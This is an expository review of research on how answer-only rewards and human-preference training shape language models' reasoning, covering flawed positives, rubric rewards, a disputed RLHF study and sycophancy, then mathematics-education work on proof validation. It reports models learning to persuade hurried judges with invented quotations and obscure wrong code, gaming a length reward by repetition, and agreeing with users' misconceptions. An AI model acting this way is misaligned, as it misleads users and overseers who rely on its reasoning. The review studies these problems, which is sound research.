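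They applied both measures to a 32-billion-parameter model before and after answer-only training. A smaller model checked each solution's reasoning several times, and the team reported results for counting the reasoning as correct if at least one check, most checks or all checks passed it. The starting model caught up on Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the starting model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and a third, with many physics problems, showed no improvement.

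In their own training run, Wen and colleagues tracked the proportion of right answers that had sound reasoning. It rose slowly from the first steps, on both easy and hard problems. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easy training problems right nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the worry about flawed positives comes from counting different things. In the earlier example of 100 responses, answer-only reward raised sound solutions from 30 to 48 and flawed positives from 20 to 32. Researchers could correctly conclude that it improves reasoning or that it produces more bad arguments, depending on which they counted. CoT-Pass@K would also rise, because it depends only on how common sound solutions are.

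Wen and colleagues saw the flawed share fall, but Ding and colleagues saw it stay level. Wen's team trained a general model with 32 billion parameters, while Ding's team trained a mathematics model with 7 billion. They used different checkers. Wen's team also averaged the share problem by problem, so a problem with one right answer counted as much as a problem with many. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, but neither team tested which does.

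The checker's errors also matter more as K grows. If a model produces 50 flawed positives on a problem and the checker has an independent 3% chance of passing each one, there is a 78% chance that at least one passes and the problem counts as soundly solved. This error probably favoured the starting model, which often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, so it doesn't undermine the lead that Wen and colleagues found. But if the checker rejected sound solutions more often when they came from the starting model, perhaps because they were less tidy, it would exaggerate the benefit of training. The team checked some verdicts on the hardest problems by hand and found them reliable.

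### Reasoning that no longer supports the answer

In a cruder failure, the model's final answer contradicts its written reasoning. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images, rewarding it for correct answers. In one example, the reasoning arrives at −11, but the response then gives 10, the correct answer. To count such cases, the researchers had a judge model work out what conclusion the reasoning led to and compare it with the final answer.

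Training raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of responses that were both right and consistent with their own reasoning barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. Right answers that contradicted their own reasoning rose from 1.7% of responses to 6.2%, which accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The consistent share peaked at about 51% after 20 to 30 steps and then fell, so stopping early would have given a better model by this measure. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, had more of these contradictions, but they increased in both models.

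This test is narrower than a check for validity. A solution that cancels the sixes in 16/64 would pass, because its reasoning leads to 1/4. But the judge needs little mathematical skill to apply the test, so its verdicts may be more reliable.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tests whether models use their written reasoning. The Stanford-led team cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If the probability barely changes, the model had in effect chosen its answer before it wrote the reasoning. For a second measure, the team removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to infer it, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts agree.

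Rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model only for its final answers lowered the first measure on 19 of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks and the second on 17. On one geometry task, the model learned to write out slopes and line equations and then use them. On a task about rearranging a grid of numbers, its reasoning shrank to a vague plan even as its accuracy improved. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

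The team attributes this to the model not needing written reasoning for many of these tasks. Where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. Rewarding the answer can do little to improve reasoning that doesn't affect it. Training the model to imitate 64 worked explanations before the reward training raised sufficiency to about 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, on eight tasks where it otherwise fell below 0.1.

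In the extreme case, a model stops writing any reasoning. This happened partway through one training run in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a paper on training models to predict which research ideas would succeed. The model still received its rewards for format and answer. Models that had first imitated worked reasoning kept writing coherent explanations under the same training algorithm, but their explanations still got shorter under a different one.

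### What changes when flawed positives earn less?

Ding and colleagues first tried withholding the reward from flawed positives by scoring every detected one as a wrong answer. The model improved more slowly at first than under answer-only reward, but it ended with higher accuracy on AIME 2024. They concluded that rewarding flawed positives helps early in training, when the model can seldom produce a fully sound solution, but holds the model back later.

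FAPO (flawed-aware policy optimization) gives a right answer with sound reasoning 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and a flawed positive 0. Training compares each response with the average of its group, so it automatically switches from encouraging flawed positives to discouraging them once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. Suppose a group of eight contains one sound solution, two flawed positives and five wrong answers. The average is −0.5, so a score of 0 is above average and training makes the flawed positives more probable. If the group later has five sound solutions, two flawed positives and one wrong answer, the average is +0.5, so a score of 0 is below average and training makes the flawed positives less probable.

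FAPO produced a smaller share of flawed positives than answer-only training, and higher accuracy on two AIME exams and a set of graduate-level science questions. It added less than 20% to the training time. A model also judged which positives were flawed, but the team checked some of the results by hand.

*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how the share of flawed positives in training data affects a model's scores. The questions were about images, and a flawed positive might give the correct count of four horses after missing one and inventing another behind a fence. The researchers built training sets of 50,000 responses with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% flawed positives, and trained a model to imitate each set. Between 0% and 30% flawed positives, the score fell from 63.1% to 61.3% on one visual mathematics benchmark and from 78.6% to 77.0% on another. A test of reading high-resolution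 images showed no clear effect. Even the model trained on 30% flawed positives beat the untrained model on all five benchmarks, so the bad examples reduced the benefit of training without cancelling it. These scores measure only whether answers are right, so they could fail to reflect damage to the reasoning.

### Training with rubrics

Mang and colleagues tested a more detailed reward. For each training problem, Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric designed to fit any valid method, with points for things like checking conditions and linking one step to the next. Gemini also scored sample solutions against these rubrics, and the team trained a small model to reproduce the scores. The team then replaced the answer check with this "rubric reward model" and left the other training settings unchanged.

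In the main result, on AIME 2024, the model trained with answer-only reward produced at least one verified sound solution in 1,024 attempts for 26.7% of problems (about 8 of 30), compared with 62.6% (about 19) for the model trained with rubric reward. The rubric-trained model also did better when only answers counted, at 83.9% against 57.9%. It had 71% fewer miracle steps (50 cases against 175) and about half as many neglected preconditions (113 against 232).

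Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer. The rubric-trained model properly solved the problem about reflecting a point, using the fact that two rounds cancel out. It then made an arithmetic mistake in an unnecessary final check, so its solution was also a flawed positive.

The human labels show a smaller improvement. People found 153 flawed positives among the rubric-trained model's 457 right answers (33%), compared with 152 among 403 (38%) for the answer-trained model, and chance could account for a gap of that size. Rubric training added 53 sound solutions but didn't reduce the number of flawed ones. The 71% fall in miracle steps comes from a separate count by Gemini. That count excludes solutions Gemini had given full marks, because a rubric reward couldn't have corrected them, so the fall applies only to flaws that the rubrics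 can detect.

Gemini also checked the solutions behind the AIME result. According to human labels on both models' solutions, it passed only 9 of 304 flawed positives but failed 93 of 555 sound solutions (17%). It failed sound solutions from the two models at nearly the same rate, so it showed no obvious bias towards the rubric-trained one. Still, Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores and judged the results, so the trained model could have learned to produce what Gemini in particular scores highly.

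Another difficulty is that the answer-trained model had no comparable teacher, so some or all of the gain could come from learning from Gemini's judgements rather than from the rubrics themselves. Separating the two would require training with Gemini's direct scores, without rubrics. Mang and colleagues considered this too expensive, estimating that scoring every step would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem instead of one.

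### Preference pairs labelled by the answer

Developers can also use final answers to build preference pairs for DPO. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a standard recipe. A model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and each pair matches a preferred solution with a right answer to a rejected one with a wrong answer. The model trains on these pairs, then repeats the process with new solutions. Nobody checks the steps, so a flawed positive, which reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning, can appear in a pair only as the preferred response. *Self-Explore* (2024), which used pairs of this kind as a baseline, notes that the risk of flawed positives is greater with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions.

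In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model learns from the answer labels themselves. They built four sets of preference pairs from the same 3,500 problems. In one set the preferred response was right and the rejected one wrong, and in another this was reversed. In the third set both responses were right, and in the fourth both were wrong. They then trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on each set. The model scored about 71.1% on mathematics benchmarks before training, and the four trained versions scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring right answers to wrong ones worked best, but the model also improved when the labels were reversed.

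Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in whether the answer is right. But the results with reversed labels also allow another explanation. The best and worst of the four runs differ by only 1.1 points, so some of the gain may come from an effect common to all four, such as practice with the format of the solutions.

A second experiment supports their view more directly. An automated judge rated each solution on five qualities, and the team trained on the pairs that differed most in one quality at a time. The most consistently useful quality was step coherence, or how well each step follows from the one before. Training on as few as 5,000 selected pairs matched or beat training on the full 16,500. Differences in coherence therefore helped the model reach right answers, but because the benchmarks scored final answers, they don't show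 whether its arguments became more valid.

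## Does training on human preferences make models more convincing without making them more correct?

Most of the training runs described so far used a program that checked the final answer. When the judge is a person, a model can raise its score by being right more often, or by getting more of its wrong answers accepted. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to measure which of these happens. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is a different Wen from the one whose team proposed CoT-Pass@K.)

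### People judging answers against the clock

The team used two tasks. For questions from the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For problems from the APPS dataset, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

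For the passages, the team trained one model against each of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the team imitated how people checked them. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

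The team then hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. None of them knew whether a response came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

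| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The paper's abstract says false acceptances rose by 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, judges accepted about 60% more of the wrong responses than before. Readers' error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

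The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise doesn't come from comparing different questions. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). In every set-up, the error rate rose for at least 71% of the judges.

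### What made the wrong answers convincing?

One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. It argued that they would no longer need to charge readers and could therefore spend their subscription income on other things, which makes little sense. After reinforcement learning, it gave the same answer but supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics. The judge agreed, citing the statistics.

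The starting model also made up evidence, but that evidence was more often irrelevant or nonsensical. It sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were still bad, but they stuck to one answer and their fallacies were harder to spot. Training had removed the signs that a hurried reader uses to recognise a bad argument.

The trained model similarly learned to write programs that passed the simple tests students wrote, even when the programs were wrong. One wrong program passed all four of its judge's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the full collection. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled and had fewer separate, named parts, so students found the logic harder to follow and relied more on tests.

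As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptances increased much less than under preference training. The explanations for answers about passages were generally unconvincing, and more readers said they were unsure. Rewarding only the answer didn't train the model to write good explanations or to make bad ones persuasive.

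The team also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on this one.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputed what the experiment shows. They reran the training on passages, using the Chatbot Arena reward model. As the original team had found, the reward rose and true accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models nearly always chose the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. Even the original team's starting model chose B 88.5% of the time.

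The code turned out to cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it rated 88.6% of the training examples as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage.

In most cases, then, the model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could improve little except persuasiveness. The model was right about half the time both before and after training, as it would be if it guessed between two answers. The original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction. Chandna and colleagues regard both as serious bugs that a developer would want to fix.

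They then ran a corrected version that gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. This meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas the original had it answer first and argue afterwards. True accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

The corrected judge had other advantages besides seeing the passage. Its instructions explained that an automatic check marked which quotations appeared in the passage, so invented evidence of the kind that fooled the readers would have stood out. The instructions also asked for a middling score when the answer was right but the argument was wrong. The run therefore compares a judge who can check very little with one who can check a lot.

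A further run shortened the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the improvement depended on showing the full passage. But the original pattern, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have removed it, and the team didn't have the computing budget to find out which. They take this as a sign that the original result is fragile.

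I̶t is weaker evidence about the effect on people.

The original study reported that the model's arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed level. That result would not fit the pattern Chandna and colleagues were looking for. Only human judges could show whether the same thing happened here, and the team did not repeat the human study.

### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed supervision was part of the design. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length texts. They also pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. In their view, the reward models' flaws differed enough from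 the human judges' weaknesses that the effect on people still counts as unintended.

Chandna and colleagues responded to the point about withheld passages. In the earlier research that inspired this design, judges who lacked the full text had other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations, but the reward models here had neither.

The objection defeats the claim that standard training produced the effect. The passage results shouldn't be used to estimate how much ordinary preference training misleads people. This probably applies to both reward models, although the re-examination retrained with only one. Nobody has shown a fault in the human measurements, however, and they show that arguments optimised for a judge without the passage also persuaded people who had it in front of them, at least when they had three minutes. That fits the theory of partially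 informed judges, in which training rewards whatever looks good to a judge who can't see everything.

The programming result also stands, with some doubt. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the training. The reward in that experiment came from a pair of easy tests designed to resemble human checking, so the less damaged half of the study involved no training on human preferences.

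Neither side disputes the general danger. Chandna and colleagues say that in theory, optimising for human approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on their users' feedback. The size of the effect remains uncertain when paid annotators supply the feedback and the judge has the relevant information.

### Do judges prefer agreement to correction?

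Sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, provides a different test. When a user states a false belief, the model can either argue for it or correct it. Any argument for the belief must contain a false premise or an invalid step, so a judge who prefers that argument has been misled.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic response that argued convincingly for the misconception. To make the sycophantic response as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the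 explained correction above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time.

Crowd workers without internet access compared the explained corrections with the sycophantic responses. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers weren't the users who held the beliefs, so flattery can't account for their mistakes. They found some bad arguments more convincing than good ones. The test was deliberately severe, because each sycophantic response was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, and few ordinary responses are selected that way.

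The effect of training was mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more inclined to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But in the misconception test, using Claude 2's reward model to choose responses made them more truthful overall, though a perfect judge would have improved them much more. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's top choice among 4,096 responses from a model told to be sycophantic was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge's choice.

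Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in 15,000 human preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

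A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), weakens the idea that human judges simply like agreement. The Meta team point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They had a model record, for responses in three preference datasets, whether the user's claim was valid and how far the response endorsed it. The model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched human ones about 92% of the time.

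In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators from five countries. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response was preferred about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

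Much of this preference was for warranted agreement. For valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it fell to 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and reversed slightly in Community Alignment, but reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. So the result depends heavily on who the judges are and what instructions they are given.

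Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that training on a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still lead a model to associate agreement itself with reward. Rewarding final answers carries the same risk.

Stronger optimisation can also magnify a small preference. A win rate of 59% corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to 1, close to the 1.5 to 1 assumed for fluency in the earlier worked example. But the 59% is an average over responses that differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show how much agreement itself contributes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* identifies a form of labeller bias that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

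Automated judges can pick up a similar bias from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the bias depends on the particular criteria in a rubric.

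### Length and confidence

Judges may also treat length or confidence as a sign of a good explanation. The misconception test is weak evidence of this. The bare and explained corrections were equally true, but the bare one lost to the sycophantic response 95% of the time, while the explained one usually won. Some of that difference is deserved, because an explanation gives readers reasons to change their minds. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from those reasons and how much from the impression a fuller response makes.

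Wen and colleagues cite several 2023 studies that address this more directly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that assertive wording led people to overlook flaws, and Kabir and colleagues found that wordy answers to programming questions had the same effect. Singhal and colleagues trained a model against a reward model that had learned from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the trained model's responses became longer and worse. The models in these studies are several generations old, and current ones write better at any length, so the size of the effect may have changed.

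The experiment on passages and programs doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature, because its trained models changed their evidence, consistency and structure all at once. A cleaner test would show judges a valid and an invalid argument, each in short and long versions or in hesitant and confident ones. Confidence would make judges more lenient if it raised acceptance of both arguments equally, and also worse at telling them apart if it raised acceptance of the invalid one more.

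Models can exploit a reward that depends directly on length. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained Gazal-R1, a 32-billion-parameter medical model, with a reward that favoured short responses when the answer was right and long ones when it was wrong. They hoped this would encourage more thought on difficult questions, but the model began repeating phrases, which increased its reward, and they had to add a penalty for repetition.

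### What do medical exams show?

Medical exams are well suited to comparing models' answers with their explanations, because the questions have agreed answers and physicians can mark the reasoning. However, the study Adly and colleagues cite doesn't support their claim that medical professionals rate models' reasoning well below the models' answers. As evidence, they cite a fall from 62.3% to 51.9% on one part of the US medical licensing exam when explanations were required.

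That study, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023), gave ChatGPT about 350 exam questions, with and without asking it to justify its choices, and scored the accuracy of its answers in both conditions. The comparison therefore shows whether asking for an explanation changes the answer, not whether marking the explanation lowers the score. The published figures, which exclude responses too vague to mark, also differ from those Adly and colleagues quote, perhaps because they used an earlier preprint.

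| Part of the exam | Answer only | Justification required |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (basic science) | 55.8% | 64.5% |
| Step 2CK (clinical knowledge) | 59.1% | 52.4% |
| Step 3 (final part) | 61.3% | 65.2% |

Accuracy fell on one part and rose on the other two. Kung and colleagues examined the questions behind the fall and found no clear pattern. *Performance of large language models at the MRCS Part A* (Yiu and Lam, 2023) reports almost no change in a similar test with 300 questions for a British surgical exam. ChatGPT scored 85.7% without justification and 84.3% with it, and Google's Bard scored 64% and 64.3%.

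The physicians in the US study did read ChatGPT's explanations. When it had to justify its choices, its explanation agreed with its answer in 99.1% of correct responses and 85.1% of wrong ones. A marker who rejected only explanations that contradicted the answer would have caught about 15% of the wrong responses. The physicians also found at least one valid and non-obvious insight in 88.9% of responses, but an explanation can contain a good insight and still reach its conclusion by an invalid step. Neither exam study counted how many right answers rested on bad reasoning.

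Flawed positives occur in medicine, though these sources give examples rather than a rate. Adly and colleagues trained their model only on multiple-choice questions in this stage, and saw it reach the right answer through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. They also describe Jin and colleagues' 2024 study of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images. The model correctly diagnosed a skin condition from photographs but failed to recognise that two lesions, seen from different angles, were the same condition.

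## Why do learners and teachers accept invalid arguments?

Time pressure and invented evidence explain why judges accepted some of the bad arguments in the experiments on passages and programs. But even without a deadline, people also accept invalid arguments that are only a few lines long and contain no made-up facts. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics education, where researchers have shown students and teachers short arguments and asked whether they are proofs.

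Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, define proof validation as reading an argument and thinking it through to decide whether it proves its theorem. The reader has to agree with or reject each claim, recall definitions, and sometimes write out steps that the author skipped, so validating a proof can take much longer than reading it. The Seldens count reading a step passively as an error even when the step is correct, because a reader who hasn't tested the step doesn't know that the proof works. A judge could read every step of a valid proof passively and still give the right verdict.

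Much of the research concerns statements that arguments leave out. A warrant is the principle, often unstated, that justifies a step from earlier statements to a new one. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin introduced the term in 1958. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) explains that a speaker gives a warrant to someone who accepts the facts but asks how they lead to the conclusion. For example, if someone concludes that 5 divides a number because it ends in 0, the warrant is that 5 divides every number ending in 0.

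Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, divide checking a step in a proof into three tasks: noticing that the step needs a warrant, working out which warrant the author had in mind, and deciding whether that warrant is valid. A reader who doesn't notice that a warrant is needed has no reason to attempt the other two tasks.

### Eight students and four short arguments

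The Seldens interviewed eight undergraduates individually for about an hour each. Half were mathematics majors and half were training to teach the subject in secondary schools. All were four or five weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student first tried to prove that, for any positive whole number *n*, if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then *n* is a multiple of 3. Two succeeded. All eight then judged four arguments for this theorem that students had submitted for a take-home test in an earlier year.

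Only one of the four is a proof. It starts from a number that isn't a multiple of 3, which must therefore have the form 3*k* + 1 or 3*k* + 2, and squares both:

$$(3k+1)^2 = 3(3k^2+2k)+1 \qquad\qquad (3k+2)^2 = 3(3k^2+4k+1)+1$$

Either way, the square is one more than a multiple of 3, so it can't be a multiple of 3 itself.

The invalid arguments have different faults. One treats odd and even numbers separately, which has little to do with multiples of 3, and makes several algebraic mistakes. Another goes directly from a fact about *n*² to the conclusion about *n*. The third assumes that *n* is a multiple of 3 and deduces that *n*² is too, which is the converse of the theorem.

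| Argument | Right at first | Wrong at first | Unsure at first | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Odd and even cases | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Jump to the conclusion | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Converse | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| All four | 15 | 8 | 9 | 26 | 6 |

Since only 15 of the 32 first verdicts were right, the Seldens conclude that the students would have done about as well by chance. This is a little harsh, because it counts every "unsure" as a failure. Of the 23 definite verdicts, 15 were right, although that is too small a sample to rule out guessing.

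In all eight wrong first verdicts, a student accepted an invalid argument. No student rejected the valid proof, either at first or at the end, so their problem was leniency, or politeness towards whoever had written the arguments.

The students mostly checked details, and few asked whether an argument as a whole proved the right theorem. In the odd-and-even argument, they puzzled over an equation that was wrong but didn't affect what followed. One student spent 15 minutes on this argument and then accepted it, objecting only to a minor problem with the notation. Only two students correctly said that the converse argument proved the converse, and they were the two who had proved the theorem themselves. The student who still accepted the converse argument at the end wrote that it was the easiest of the four to understand.

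The Seldens think that students relied on a feeling of understanding, which is useful to mathematicians but often misleads beginners. An argument that leaves out the difficult part can be easier to follow than one that includes it. The students said that they read proofs slowly and more than once, and made sure that each step followed, so their accounts did not reveal the problem. Asking judges whether they checked the reasoning is therefore unlikely to reveal much about whether they did.

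### What changed under questioning

By the end of the interviews, 26 of the 32 verdicts were right. One student, whom the Seldens call KC, read the converse argument aloud and at first thought it was a proof. She also said it looked a lot like the odd-and-even argument. The interviewer, surprised, asked her about the comparison and later asked whether she had finished. KC began to explain, stopped, thought in silence for 30 seconds and said she didn't think it was a proof. When asked where the letter *m* had come from, she looked back and saw that the argument began with *n* = 3*m*, when only *n*² = 3*m* was justified.

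The interviewer never told the students whether an argument was a proof. But she was also their course teacher, and she answered their questions about how mathematicians write proofs. The students also had more time, saw all four arguments side by side, and eventually had to give a verdict even if they were unsure. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell which of these helped.

Questioning also helped more with some kinds of mistake than others. The number of unsure verdicts fell from nine to none, but false acceptances fell only from eight to six. The students became much better at recognising the converse, but three of them still wrongly accepted the odd-and-even argument, the same number as at the start.

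### The same argument with 4 in place of 3

The argument that jumps to its conclusion is short enough to examine in full. Apart from some repetition, it runs:

$$n^2 = 3x, \quad\text{so}\quad n \cdot n = 3x, \quad\text{so 3 divides } n$$

Here *x* is a whole number. The middle statement only rewrites the first, so the proof depends entirely on the last step. A true warrant would justify that step: if 3 divides the product of two whole numbers, it divides at least one of them. Both numbers here are *n*, so 3 would have to divide *n*. The warrant is a case of Euclid's lemma, which holds for every prime number. But the author doesn't mention it or give any other reason for the step. As the Seldens point out, filling the gap would amount to proving the theorem.

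Replacing the 3 shows why the omission matters:

$$n^2 = 4x, \quad\text{so}\quad n \cdot n = 4x, \quad\text{so 4 divides } n$$

If *n* is 2 and *x* is 1, the first two statements are true and the last is false, because 4 divides 2² but not 2. Nothing in the original lines depended on the number being 3, so if they proved the theorem, the new lines would prove something false.

The valid proof behaves differently under the same substitution. A number that isn't a multiple of 4 can have the form 4*k* + 2, and

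$$(4k+2)^2 = 4(4k^2+4k+1)$$

which is a multiple of 4. The proof therefore breaks down at an identifiable line, and that line shows where it used a fact about 3 that isn't true of 4. (The test works in only one direction. A substitution that leads to a false conclusion exposes a gap, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the argument is valid.)

The invalid pattern often reaches a true conclusion. Among the numbers from 2 to 12, the conclusion is true for 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 11, and false for 4, 8, 9 and 12. In general, it is true whenever no square larger than 1 divides the number, which holds for about 61% of whole numbers. Someone who checked only the conclusion would accept this argument most of the time, far more often than they would accept digit cancelling.

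How much a proof may leave out depends on its readers and its purpose. A number theorist writing for colleagues could use Euclid's lemma without comment. But the argument can't be excused as shorthand here, because these students were asked to prove one of the lemma's simplest consequences, and silently assuming the lemma left nothing to prove.

A reader who can't find a warrant may also suspect that they are at fault. KC followed the argument as far as *n*·*n* = 3*x*, tried to write out the rest and couldn't. She first thought that she might not understand the concept. She decided that the argument wasn't a proof, but reserved the right to change her mind. A less confident reader, or one who took the author for an expert, could easily have accepted the step.

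### Rejecting a proof for the wrong reason

The missing warrant in the previous example was true, but sometimes a missing warrant is false. Suppose a proof shows that every term of a sequence is larger than the one before, and concludes that the sequence grows without limit. This step assumes that every increasing sequence grows without limit, but 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... increases forever and never reaches 1. The conclusion might still be true of the sequence in the proof, so a reader who checked only the conclusion wouldn't notice the error.

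In a 2005 study, Alcock and Weber showed 13 mathematics undergraduates a flawed proof in real analysis. Weber (2008) reports in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* that only six students rejected the proof, and only two of them did so for a legitimate mathematical reason. Most didn't work out why each step was supposed to follow from earlier ones and check whether that reason held.

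Four students therefore reached the right verdict for a bad reason, the judging equivalent of a flawed positive. A developer who recruited judges by testing their verdicts on this proof would accept six of the 13, but only two of those six had shown that they could find its flaw. The other four might reject a valid proof for the same bad reasons. Asking judges to point to the faulty step would separate the two groups, though it would mean some extra work for the judges and whoever checks their answers.

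### Format and algebra as signs of rigour

Readers who don't check an argument's warrants must judge it some other way, such as by its form. In a 1989 study, Martin and Harel found that trainee elementary school teachers often judged arguments more by form than by content. Weber reports that these trainees would accept flawed arguments in the traditional two-column layout, which puts statements on the left and reasons on the right, but reject valid proofs written as paragraphs. The two-column layout makes every step appear to have a reason, but readers still have to check whether each reason supports its step.

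Teaching experience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Secondary School Mathematics Teachers' Conceptions of Proof*, Knuth (2002) interviewed 16 practising secondary teachers and gave them written tasks. According to Weber, the teachers were highly qualified, yet they had serious difficulty with validation, and many would accept flawed arguments as proofs. Their job includes judging other people's reasoning, so a developer might well have considered them good candidates for labelling a model's solutions.

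Algebra can give a similar impression of rigour. In *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, Healy and Hoyles (2000) asked high-attaining 14- and 15-year-olds in England which argument would get the best mark and which was closest to what they would do themselves. Algebraic arguments were a popular choice for the best mark, but for their own approach students preferred arguments that they could evaluate and found convincing, and these weren't algebraic. Inglis and Alcock add that students expected algebraic arguments to earn the best mark even when the algebra was mathematically nonsensical.

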